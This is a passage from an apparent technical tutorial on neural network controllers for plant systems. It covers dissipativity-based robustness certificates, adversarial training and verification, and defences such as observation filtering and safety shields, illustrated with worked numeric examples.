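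Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller together with a certificate that also covers disturbances and errors in the model of the plant. The certificate is based on dissipativity, which extends the idea of a Lyapunov function. It requires a storage function V that is never negative and satisfies, for every disturbance d within a stated limit,

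V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²,

where e is the quantity that should stay small. (Here γ is a performance level and not the discount factor.) Adding this up over a run that starts with V = 0 shows that the sum of ‖e‖² is at most γ² times the sum of ‖d‖².

The clipped controller has a simple certificate of this kind. In its middle region, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.2x − δ, where the observation error δ is the disturbance and the state x is the quantity that should stay small. The certificate requires V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²δ² − x². With V = 1.25x² and γ = 1.25, the right side exceeds the left by 0.2(x + 1.25δ)², which is never negative, so the certificate holds as long as the observation stays between −1 and 1.

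For a neural controller, Junnarkar and colleagues use a second network as part of V. During training, PGD searches for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, and the training adjusts both the controller and V to remove the violations. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN finds the largest region in which it can prove the conditions. In their experiments, the certified regions had up to 78 times the volume of those from a baseline that replaces nonlinear parts of the system with quadratic limits and solves matrix inequalities. That is a factor of about 9 in each direction for two state variables, and about 3 for four. The improvement combines the effects of further controller training and a tighter verifier.

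### Protection while the controller runs

Some defences clean the policy's observations and leave the policy unchanged. In the steering example, the controller knows its own commands, so it can calculate how far the vehicle has moved since the start. With a perturbation budget of 0.04, each observation then limits the starting position to an interval 0.08 wide. The true starting position must lie in all of these intervals, so the controller can use the midpoint of their intersection as its estimate.

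This defeats the attack that holds the vehicle in front of the wall. Suppose the first false observation makes the controller go right, so the estimated starting position is below zero. After one step, the vehicle is 0.05 further to the right. To make the controller reverse, the attacker would have to raise the estimated starting position to at least 0.05, but the first observation already limits it to less than 0.04. The estimate works like the stored choice in a controller with hysteresis. If wind can also push the vehicle by an unknown amount, the interval widens at every step, and the attacker can shift the estimate further.

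The same check can detect an attack, because an empty intersection means that some observation exceeded the assumed budget. An attacker who adds a constant error within the budget never produces an empty intersection, but such an error can only change the side on which the vehicle passes. No such simple model is known for images. Li and colleagues mention a method by Sun and Zheng (2024) that estimates the true state and cleans the observation with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The cleaning network is also a learned function with its own sensitive directions, so a tester has to attack it and the policy together.

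A shield checks actions instead of observations. Before an action reaches the plant, the shield calculates whether the action could take the state outside a set in which a trusted backup controller can keep it safe. If so, the shield applies the backup's action instead. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the backup can be the clipped controller, which keeps the state between −5 and 5 from every start in that range when observation errors are at most 0.1. At an observation of 3.525, the flawed controller proposes +1. The true state could be as high as 3.625, which this action would take to 5.35, so the shield applies −1. Everywhere else in the range, it leaves the flawed controller's action unchanged. The shielded controller recovers from every start between −5 and 5, and the attacker can no longer exploit the band.

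A shield that checks one step at a time is not enough for the steering example, because by the time a single reversal is dangerous, the vehicle can no longer avoid the wall. The shield has to act while there is still time for a complete escape. Seven steps before the wall, it can choose the side that the observation indicates and keep steering that way. At worst, the vehicle is then 0.04 on the wrong side of the centre, and seven steps of 0.05 take it to 0.31, just past the edge of the wall at 0.3. With six steps, it would reach only 0.26 and collide.

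The guarantee also depends on an accurate plant model. If the state in the first example really grows by a factor of 1.3 per step instead of 1.2, the range from which any controller can recover shrinks from 5 to 3.33. A shield built for the old range would accept an action that takes the state to 4, where the backup could no longer recover it.
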